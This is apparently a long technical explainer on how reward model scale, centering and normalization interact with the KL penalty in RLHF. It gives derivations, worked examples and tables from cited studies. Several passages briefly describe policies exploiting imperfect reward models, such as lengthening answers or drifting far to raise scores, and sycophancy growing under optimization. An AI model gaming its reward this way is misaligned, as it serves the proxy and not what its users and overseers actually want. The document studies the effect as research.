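# How reward scale, centering and normalization distort comparisons between reward models

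## From a reward model's score to a change in the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number estimating how good people would find the answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To find out which of several reward models is best, researchers often run this last stage once with each, using the same settings, and compare the resulting language models.

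With that design, two reward models that rank answers identically can turn the same starting model into different language models. Suppose reward models A and B put every set of answers in the same order, but B's scores are exactly twice A's. They have the same ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of test examples in which the preferred answer outscores all the others. Training normally subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose a change in behaviour, such as longer answers with more examples, raises A's average score by 0.5 and adds 0.6 to the penalty. Under A, the change produces a net loss of 0.1, so training avoids it. Under B, it raises the average score by 1.0 for the same penalty, a net gain of 0.4, so training favours it.

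*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates nearly the same situation. A factor α multiplies the reward while the drift penalty stays fixed. The task is simple enough to compute the gradients exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain the outcome. Training levelled off at a much lower reward when α was below 1, and reached a higher reward but moved further from the starting point when α was above 1. The direction of the effect is clear, but a toy task gives little indication of how large it would be in a language model.

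The difference between A and B disappears if training rescales the scores before combining them with the penalty. Many recipes rescale something, but not always at that point. To tell what a comparison measured, one has to trace the score from the reward model to the parameter update.

### The reward model and the objective

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single score, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The training data are pairs of answers to one prompt, in which a person (or another AI model) has marked one as chosen, y_c, and the other as rejected, y_r. The standard loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook of the field, writes it as

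$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and a difference of 2 to 88%. So A and B are not quite the same model of human preference: B is more confident about each choice. Adding one constant to both scores changes nothing at all.

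In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model under training is called the policy, π. A fixed copy of it, usually from the moment before this stage began, is the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

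The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The KL coefficient β weights the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Because β converts units of divergence into units of score, a value such as 0.05 means little until one knows how large the scores are. *IncentRL* (2026) makes this point about a related penalty, noting that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the best policies unchanged.

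### From scores to advantages

No one can compute that maximum directly for a language model, so training climbs towards it with a policy gradient. The policy samples some answers. For each one, the training code computes the direction in parameter space that would make the answer more likely, then moves the parameters along that direction if the answer did well and against it if the answer did badly:

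$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

J is the quantity to maximize, and θ is the policy's parameters. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than a baseline, such as the average answer to the same prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. The reward model affects the policy's update only through A. The KL penalty may be included in A or added as a separate term. The common algorithms differ mostly in how they compute A.

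PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second large network, called the value network, alongside the policy to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this prediction, so different tokens in one answer can have different advantages. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers. To limit how far those steps can go, it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

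RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no value network. It samples K answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the mean score of the other K − 1. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, also compares answers to the same prompt, but subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

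If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO compares the best answer with the average of the other three, which is 2, and gives it an advantage of 4. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 3 and divides by the standard deviation of 2.16, which gives the same answer an advantage of 1.39. Doubling every score doubles RLOO's advantage to 8 but leaves GRPO's at 1.39. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. Its advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor, as Lambert shows, so it also doubles with the scores.

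### From a gradient to a step

The optimizer turns the gradient's direction and length into a change in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, this change is the gradient times a small constant called the learning rate, so doubling the gradient's length doubles the size of the change.

Gradient clipping and the optimizer usually alter the gradient before it changes the parameters. Clipping shrinks the gradient to a set maximum length, measured across all parameters, if it is longer, and keeps its direction. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. The gradient's size affects both the numerator and the denominator, so it largely cancels. *Bridging Exploration and Loss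 of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes Adam as scale-invariant, unlike plain gradient descent. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the cancellation is inexact in AdamW, a common version of Adam, because of ε, gradient clipping, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero regardless of the gradient.

### Where a score can change on the way

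*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of these steps for PPO, based on rebuilding OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. The order below combines that account with Lambert's example code and a few other recipes.

1. A fixed shift or rescaling, which developers set before reinforcement learning starts. Huang and colleagues added a constant to the reward model's output so that human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. The method in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also fixes the spread: it scores a large sample of answers from the starting policy and uses their mean and standard deviation, frozen, to standardize every later score.
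2. Overrides and bounds. A summary that lacked the token marking its end received a flat −1 from Huang and colleagues, whatever the reward model's output. That −1 is mild if typical scores range over ten points and severe if they range over one. Some implementations squeeze all scores into the interval from 0 to 1.
3. The KL penalty, in PPO and RLOO. PPO subtracts it token by token, and the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. RLOO adds the penalty up over the answer and subtracts the total from the score.
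4. Reward whitening, an optional division by the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. In the version that Huang and colleagues document, the code puts the mean back afterwards, so only the spread changes.
5. The baseline: the value network's prediction in PPO, the other answers' mean in RLOO, the group's mean in GRPO. PPO implementations often clip the value network's own training too, by limiting how much credit a prediction earns for moving more than about 0.2 from its earlier value. That 0.2 is in units of reward.
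6. Division of the advantages by a standard deviation. PPO commonly takes it over the whole batch (advantage whitening), GRPO over the answers to one prompt.
7. Clipping of the probability ratio, in PPO and GRPO. The limit applies to the ratio and not to the advantage, as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, but larger advantages push the ratio to its limit sooner. In that paper's own runs the ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.05, so clipping almost never acted. With a single gradient step per batch it cannot act at all.
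8. The KL penalty, in GRPO. The standard implementation adds it to the loss here, after normalizing the scores.
9. Gradient clipping.
10. Adam's division by the running size of the gradient, followed by multiplication by the learning rate.

Few recipes use every item, and two recipes with the same name may use different ones. Lambert notes that the popular open-source tools vary considerably in these details. The order also matters. Dividing at step 4 scales the score and the KL penalty together, which preserves the balance between them, while dividing at step 1 scales only the score and so changes that balance.

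### What counts as a confound

A confound here is a difference in results that comes from units or settings but that the experimenter credits to the quality of the reward model. If B's policy is the better assistant, a researcher may conclude that B is the better reward model, even though A would have done just as well with half the β. The policy's dependence on its training set-up is not always a confound. Shang and colleagues argue that how well a reward works depends heavily on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, and some of that dependence is a real property of the reward. The part of a difference that is suspect is the part that would vanish if someone multiplied one model's scores by a constant or added a constant to them.

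Reward models can differ in offset and scale even when one team builds them with the same recipe. Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. On validation data, the average scores were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, with standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. These standard deviations pool all prompts, so they do not show how much scores vary within a single prompt. For the middle size, the average score also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The largest model was the most accurate (69%, against 63% for the smallest) and had the widest spread of scores. Training one policy against each model, at the same β and without rescaling, would therefore change both the accuracy and the scale of the reward. There is even less reason to expect reward models from different teams to match. *DARC* (2026) combines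 several reward models and standardizes each one's scores per prompt because they may differ in scale and offset.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) warns that raw rewards from different reward systems are not comparable, so it also reports a normalized reward and a common measure of accuracy. These additions make the reported results comparable, but they do not undo any effect the raw scale had during training.

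*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which introduces a family of reasoning models, trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same RLHF recipe. The largest reward model gave the best scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on the AIME25 mathematics competition. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. This may well reflect a flaw in the small reward model, but a policy will also exploit any imperfect reward model more when training optimizes more strongly against it. Whether the reward models' units contributed to the result depends on which of the ten steps the recipe contained.

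A sweep over β in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) shows that using the same β for different reward models can favour one over another. The best β changed with the reward model. As β shrank, performance fell sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but not with a 70-billion-parameter one, which also gave better results than the smaller model at a small β. The paper attributes this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimize, meaning that training can raise a policy's score further before its real quality drops. However, a narrower spread of scores in the larger model would also lower its best β, and the sweep alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

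## What preference data leaves undetermined in a reward score

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so preference labels contain no information about the scores' absolute level. The labels do contain some information about the scale, but only through how often people agree with each other.

### Offsets

The constant that cancels out of a comparison can differ from prompt to prompt. Add an amount b(x) to every score for prompt x, and the predicted probability of a preference becomes

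$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_c)+b(x)]-[r(x,y_r)+b(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses in a comparison does not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences. The constant cancels out of every difference, so the regression cannot estimate it.

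This freedom causes trouble when developers combine reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models, hoping that individual models' errors would cancel when they took, for instance, the median score for each answer. But if every model has its own offset b(x), the median and the minimum partly reflect which model has a low offset on that prompt. The researchers therefore added a penalty η(r_c + r_r)² to the loss, where η is a small weight and r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, however far apart they are, so it settles an offset for each prompt without forcing the gap between them to shrink.

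Without such a penalty, the offset is a by-product of training. The last layer of a reward model usually computes w·h + a, where h is the network's final hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer), w is a list of weights, and a is a constant. Because the constant cancels out of every difference between scores, it receives no gradient from the loss, and Huang and colleagues could reset it after training without affecting the model's rankings. Offsets that vary by prompt come from w·h. The network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning to separate answers to one prompt also moves the average score on others, and the loss does not correct the shift.

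The loss does not change when a prompt's offset changes, but the offsets a model learns need not be random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the answers to 378 prompts, four per prompt, and used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of the pool. Human raters had scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Subtracting from each score the model's average on other answers to the same prompt preserves every within-prompt ranking, yet it lowered the mean rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Its offsets evidently held information about which prompts had the better answers, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not reward learning it. Whether that information helps train a policy depends on the kind of centering used in training.

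### Scale and the consistency of labels

Suppose many people compare the same two answers and a fraction p of them prefer the first. If the reward model puts a gap Δ between the scores, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, which means

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When people prefer one response in a pair 75% of the time, the fitted gap is ln 3, about 1.10. At 90% it is ln 9, about 2.20, exactly twice as wide. An even split gives a gap of zero.

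The gap between two answers' scores therefore measures how much people agree on which is better, not how much better it is. The gap will be wide if one answer only fixes a typo in the other, because nearly everyone will prefer it, and narrow if the answers differ in an important way that divides experts.

Preference data don't determine the unit of reward, even across a whole dataset. One standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has an underlying quality, and that a judge perceives the difference in quality plus random noise of typical size s. The probability of preferring the first answer is then σ((q₁ − q₂)/s). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that setting s to 1 gives the usual formula, so one unit of reward is, by convention, a quality difference equal to the typical size of the judges' noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser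 (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise differ between prompts. Multiplying the qualities and the noise on one prompt by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary labels can determine only the ratio of quality differences to noise.

Careful annotators tend to produce a reward model with a wider spread than careless ones who hold the same views. Labeling errors can also shrink some gaps proportionally more than others. If a data-entry fault flips 10% of labels at random, a 90% preference shows up as 82% and its gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52, a loss of 31%. A 75% preference shows up as 70% and its gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, a loss of 23%. The order stays the same, but multiplying by a single constant c would not turn one set of gaps into the other.

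Some datasets also record how much better the preferred answer is, which could in principle supply the missing unit. Suppose each strength rating corresponds to a known margin in units of reward, and the model subtracts that margin from the score gap before comparing the result with the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt's scale is then recoverable if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one per answer. For example, if A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins and the scale remains undetermined. If A instead beats C by only 1, no three numbers fit, and the mismatch determines the scale. A single comparison can never meet this condition, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of answers. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the model's comparison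 scores, which real labels do not provide.

### What the training recipe adds

Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so p is 1 and the formula above has no finite answer. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. Statisticians call data separable when a model can rank every pair correctly. A large network can come close to doing so because it can memorize pairs. The final scale then depends on when training stops, the learning rate, and any regularization (a term or rule that discourages extreme values), such as weight decay.

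It also depends on which version of the loss the developers chose. Two studies of reward model training compare several: Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, and Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*. For a pair with one label, these losses push the gap Δ to quite different places:

| Loss | Where the push to widen the gap ends |
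|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry, −log σ(Δ) | Nowhere; it only weakens |
| Margin, −log σ(Δ − m) | Nowhere; reaching the same loss takes a gap wider by m |
| Label smoothing, which treats each label as 10% likely to be wrong | At Δ = ln 9, about 2.20 |
| Hinge, max(0, m − Δ) | At Δ = m |
| Normalized, −log σ(Δ / √(r_c² + r_r²)) | At no particular gap; only the ratio of the two scores matters |

Doubling both scores leaves the normalized loss unchanged, but adding a constant to both changes it. The loss therefore determines the offset of the scores but not their scale, which is the reverse of the usual case.

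Accuracy changes only slightly with some of these choices. Xie and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, with the plain loss, 71.2% with a margin and 70.0% with label smoothing. Hong and colleagues found that the hinge loss sometimes beat the plain loss on answers from unfamiliar language models, while the normalized loss did worse in every test. A developer who chooses a training recipe by accuracy could easily change the units of the reward without noticing.

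### Hidden states

A score is the product of the length of the weight vector w, the length of the hidden state h, and the cosine of the angle between them. Hong and colleagues examined which of these grows as training widens the score gaps. They started w at a length of about 1, as is usual, and it was still close to 1 after training with four random seeds per model. The hidden states grew instead. The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers rose steadily over training and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large values.

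This pattern follows from the gradient. The size of the update to w is proportional to σ(−Δ) times the distance between the two hidden states. Early in training, that distance is small because a language model's hidden states sit close together. Later, σ(−Δ) is small because the score gaps have widened. As a result, w barely moves, and longer training widens the spread of the scores mainly by stretching the hidden states.

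Hong and colleagues regard the stretching as a cause of poor generalization and propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization to limit it. The method averages all the chosen and rejected scores in a training batch, squares the average, and adds the result to the loss with a weight λ. Reward models trained with this term had much more uniform hidden-state lengths, and the range of lengths stayed similar on new prompts and on answers from new language models. These models also agreed best with a stronger reward model that stood in for human judgement, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

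The paper's explanation of why this works is less convincing than the measurements. The derivative of a squared batch average is proportional to that average and is the same for every answer in the batch. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each individual score, which would pull outliers back hardest. The penalty actually moves the chosen and rejected scores together, so it can narrow the gap between them only indirectly, through the parameters that all scores share. Its direct effect is on the offset, and is strong for the overall mean but weak for prompts whose average score is extreme.

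Changing λ involved a trade-off in accuracy. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with different values of λ and tested them on RM-Bench, which groups its pairs by difficulty.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
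| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The model in the top row is another team's published one, so its recipe may differ in other ways, but the trend is just as clear across the remaining rows. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by about eight points while accuracy on easy pairs fell by more than five, and the overall figure hardly moved. A policy trained on such a model could differ from one trained on the plain version because of either the better discrimination on hard pairs or the changed units of the score. The authors trained policies on both, and how they handled scale belongs with the other published comparisons.

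Xie and colleagues treat the same distance between hidden states as a cause of unequal learning. The size of the update from one pair is roughly the prediction error times this distance. Two answers with nearly the same wording, such as a correct program and a copy with one faulty line, have nearly the same hidden state, so the pair produces a small update even when the model ranks it wrongly. Among pairs with similar prediction errors, the updates still grew with distance. Of the RewardBench categories, reasoning had the smallest distances between paired answers and produced the weakest updates.

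NormBT multiplies the loss on each pair by the running average of the distance between responses over recent batches, divided by the distance between that pair's two responses. Pairs with similar responses therefore count for more. Over five seeds, NormBT raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by 5.2 points (±2.1) and the RewardBench average by 1.5 points (±0.6), with no clear change on safety. Without the running average, the RewardBench average fell to 67.8%, well below the score with the plain loss, because the typical distance drifts so much during training that it changes the overall strength of the updates.

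Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the best answer out of many, so NormBT's effect on the spread of scores is an inference. Its weight multiplies the whole loss for a pair, so it would not change the ideal gap if many people had labelled each pair. With one label per pair and one pass through the data, however, the weight affects how wide each gap becomes. Under the plain loss, some reward models may therefore have narrow gaps on reasoning prompts because the answers look alike, even where people would agree on which is correct. The scale would then vary between kinds of prompt within a single model, and multiplying all scores by one constant could not correct that.

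### Three sizes and four seeds

In the summarization reward models that Huang and colleagues trained, the data constrained the offset only loosely and the scale much more tightly. All three model sizes were trained on the same 92,858 pairs, for one pass, with the same learning rate. Each entry below is an average over four seeds, ± the standard deviation between seeds.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
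| Mean score | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 4.783 ± 1.545 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |
| Lowest score | −5.461 ± 1.754 | −5.039 ± 2.547 | −3.016 ± 1.421 |
| Highest score | 8.273 ± 0.993 | 5.961 ± 2.450 | 11.750 ± 2.203 |
| Validation accuracy | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

Changing only the seed moved the mean score by 1 to 2.5 points, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. The standard deviation of the scores varied by only 4 to 15% between seeds. This follows from the likelihood, because the loss constrains the gaps between scores but not their shared offset.

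The scale differed more between model sizes. The 6.9B model's standard deviation was 40% larger than the 2.8B model's. A wide spread is not a reliable sign of a better, more confident reward model, because the 1B model had a wider spread than the 2.8B model but lower accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model's accuracy at each reward gap matched the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts, for example, that the model is right 73% of the time when the gap is 1. Accuracy rose with the gap but did not follow the predicted curve. They suspect this is because the validation data is varied; the 1B model's accuracy on it ranged from 51% to 77% between batches of annotations. Even within a single model, a one-unit difference in reward does not always correspond to the same degree of human agreement.

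### Within-prompt and between-prompt spread

The standard deviations in the table mix two kinds of variation. For any set of prompts and answers, the variance of the scores splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(r\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_y[r\mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

Adding b(x) leaves the within-prompt variance unchanged but can change the between-prompt variance to almost any value. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 1 and 3, and the answers to another score 6 and 8. The within-prompt variance is 1, the between-prompt variance is 6.25, and the overall standard deviation is 2.69. Subtracting 5 from both scores on the second prompt reduces the overall standard deviation to 1 without changing the model's preferences between answers to the same prompt.

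Differences between prompts account for much of the variance in real reward models' scores. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share at 34 to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was 26% for human ratings and 45 to 65% for eighteen automatic scorers. The free offset in the Bradley–Terry loss cannot fully explain the models' large shares, because three of the six reward models had learned from ratings, which do constrain the offset, and two commercial chatbots acting as judges had shares of 46 and 50% on HelpSteer2.

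These shares make the pooled figures from the summarization models hard to interpret. If each model's between-prompt share were between 34 and 64%, the within-prompt standard deviation would be between 1.15 and 1.55 for the 6.9B model and between 0.82 and 1.11 for the 2.8B model. The 40% difference in overall spread could then correspond to a within-prompt difference of anywhere from 4% to 90%. Within-prompt spread matters because the KL penalty trades off against differences between answers to the same prompt. It also depends on which answers are scored. A policy whose answers to a prompt are all alike will show a smaller within-prompt spread than a dataset that collects answers from many different models.

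### Scorers with other units

Many reward models do not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Some are trained by regression to predict a human rating, often from 0 to 4. Such a model must match the average rating on each prompt as well as the differences, so the rating form sets both its offset and its scale. A score gap of 1 then means one step on the form, which has no fixed relation to the 73% chance of being preferred that the same gap implies under Bradley–Terry. Eisenstein and colleagues exempted models of this kind from their penalty because the training data already determine the offset.

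Others are classifiers that output a probability, for instance that a summary is faithful to its source. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation can never exceed 0.5, less than a third of the smallest summarization model's 1.66. Converting an unbounded score to a probability also shrinks differences near 0 and 1 more than those in the middle, so the two scores rank answers identically but space them differently.

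Language models used as judges score answers in yet another unit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two of them to rate each answer ten times with a single digit, then averaged the ratings. Even so, 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied under one judge and 36% under the other, and rescaling can't separate tied answers.

Pairwise accuracy does not reflect these differences in units. In a controlled experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on ratings, with and without the loss term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. Removing this term raised pairwise accuracy slightly, from 75.3% to 76.1%. But when each model chose the best 30% of answers across all prompts, the choices made without the term were worse by 0.12 rating points, and they were worse for all five seeds.

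## Reward scale and the KL coefficient

How strict a given β is depends on how large the scores are. A formula for the best policy shows by how much.

### The best policy for a given β

Take one prompt x and treat the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

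and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, solve this kind of problem token by token with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. The same steps work for whole answers. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability is zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta-\lambda=0.$$

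Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives any policy π a value of β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The second term is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is unique.

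Adding a prompt offset b(x) to every score does not change the best policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), which cancels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar cancellation to fine-tune image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. They cannot compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the mean over a group of images made from one prompt removes it.

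A reward scale c does not cancel. **Multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c**, because the exponent becomes cr/β, which equals r/(β/c). *Sequence Tutor* (2016), an early method for fine-tuning sequence generators, maximizes the reward divided by a constant, minus the divergence, so there is only one number to set for both the reward scale and β.

The equivalence also holds during training, before the policy reaches the optimum, because

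$$c\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=c\,\Big[r-\frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

The two objectives are proportional, so at every policy their gradients point the same way and differ only in length, by the factor c.

Agreement at the optimum alone would be a much weaker guarantee, because two set-ups with the same theoretical optimum can produce policies of different quality if they are trained differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a single round of training at β/k with k rounds at β, each using the previous round's result as its reference policy. Each of the k rounds multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so in theory both methods end at the same policy. In the paper's experiments, they reached similar scores from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly higher with k rounds.

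### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the better one scores 1 point more. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/0.5) = 7.4, so its probability is 7.4/8.4, or 0.88. The divergence from the reference policy is

$$0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.5}+0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.5}\approx 0.33\text{ nats},$$

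where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

| Score gap | β | Probability of the better answer | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Doubling the scores almost doubles the divergence, and doubling β as well restores the first result exactly.

With two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the policy always gives the same answer. A language model can write many more answers, so its divergence can be far larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy could produce. If those answers together had a reference probability of one in a billion, the divergence would approach 20.7 nats.

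### The effective KL coefficient

To compare β across reward models, one can divide it by the spread of the scores. The effective KL coefficient is β/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a reward model's scores over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy raises the average score by σ²/β, which is σ/β standard deviations, and its divergence is

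$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Both results depend only on the ratio of β to σ. For other distributions the shape matters too, so two reward models with the same σ can lead to different policies if one gives a few rare answers extremely high scores.

Huang and colleagues trained policies against their 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B summarization reward models, all at β = 0.05. The last column below is σ/β, the KL divergence at which the penalty cancels a one-standard-deviation increase in score.

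| Reward model | Standard deviation of scores | β / standard deviation | Nats per standard deviation gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.657 | 0.030 | 33 |
| 2.8B | 1.361 | 0.037 | 27 |
| 6.9B | 1.912 | 0.026 | 38 |

Relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty was about 40% stronger in the 2.8B run than in the 6.9B run, although both used the same β. The formula for normally distributed scores can't be used to estimate the actual divergences here, because it would put the average score 27 to 38 standard deviations above the starting point, and no summary scores that high. The exchange rate in the last column doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

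The 40% is uncertain because these standard deviations pool all prompts, while the KL penalty is weighed only against reward variation within each prompt. As estimated earlier, the within-prompt difference could be anywhere from 4% to 90%.

The worst failures in these experiments probably came from a poor reward model rather than a weak effective penalty. Two of the 1B runs drifted to divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, or about 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of the 1B model's scores. Even after the penalty, both runs had a higher training reward than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. The 1B model's effective coefficient was between those of the two larger models, but on a set of preference pairs the 1B model agreed with GPT-3.5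 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger models. A stronger penalty might still have stopped the two runs earlier.

### How a shared β can reverse a ranking

Because reward models are imperfect, a weaker KL penalty can make the policy worse. According to Lambert, the true objective usually improves at first and then declines as training pushes the score up. The peak comes at a different point for each reward model. A single β can stop one run before its peak and let another go past it, and the ranking of the final policies then depends on which β the researchers chose.

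The formula for the best policy explains the decline. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that if an undesirable trait is over-represented among the high-scoring answers of the starting model, stronger optimization makes it more common. Suppose a fraction p of the starting model's answers have the trait, and they score d points higher on average than the rest. While optimization is weak, expanding the exponential shows that the trait's share grows by approximately

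$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,d}{\beta}.$$

Doubling all the scores doubles d and therefore the first-order growth. This growth is close to zero if the starting model almost never or almost always shows the trait, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

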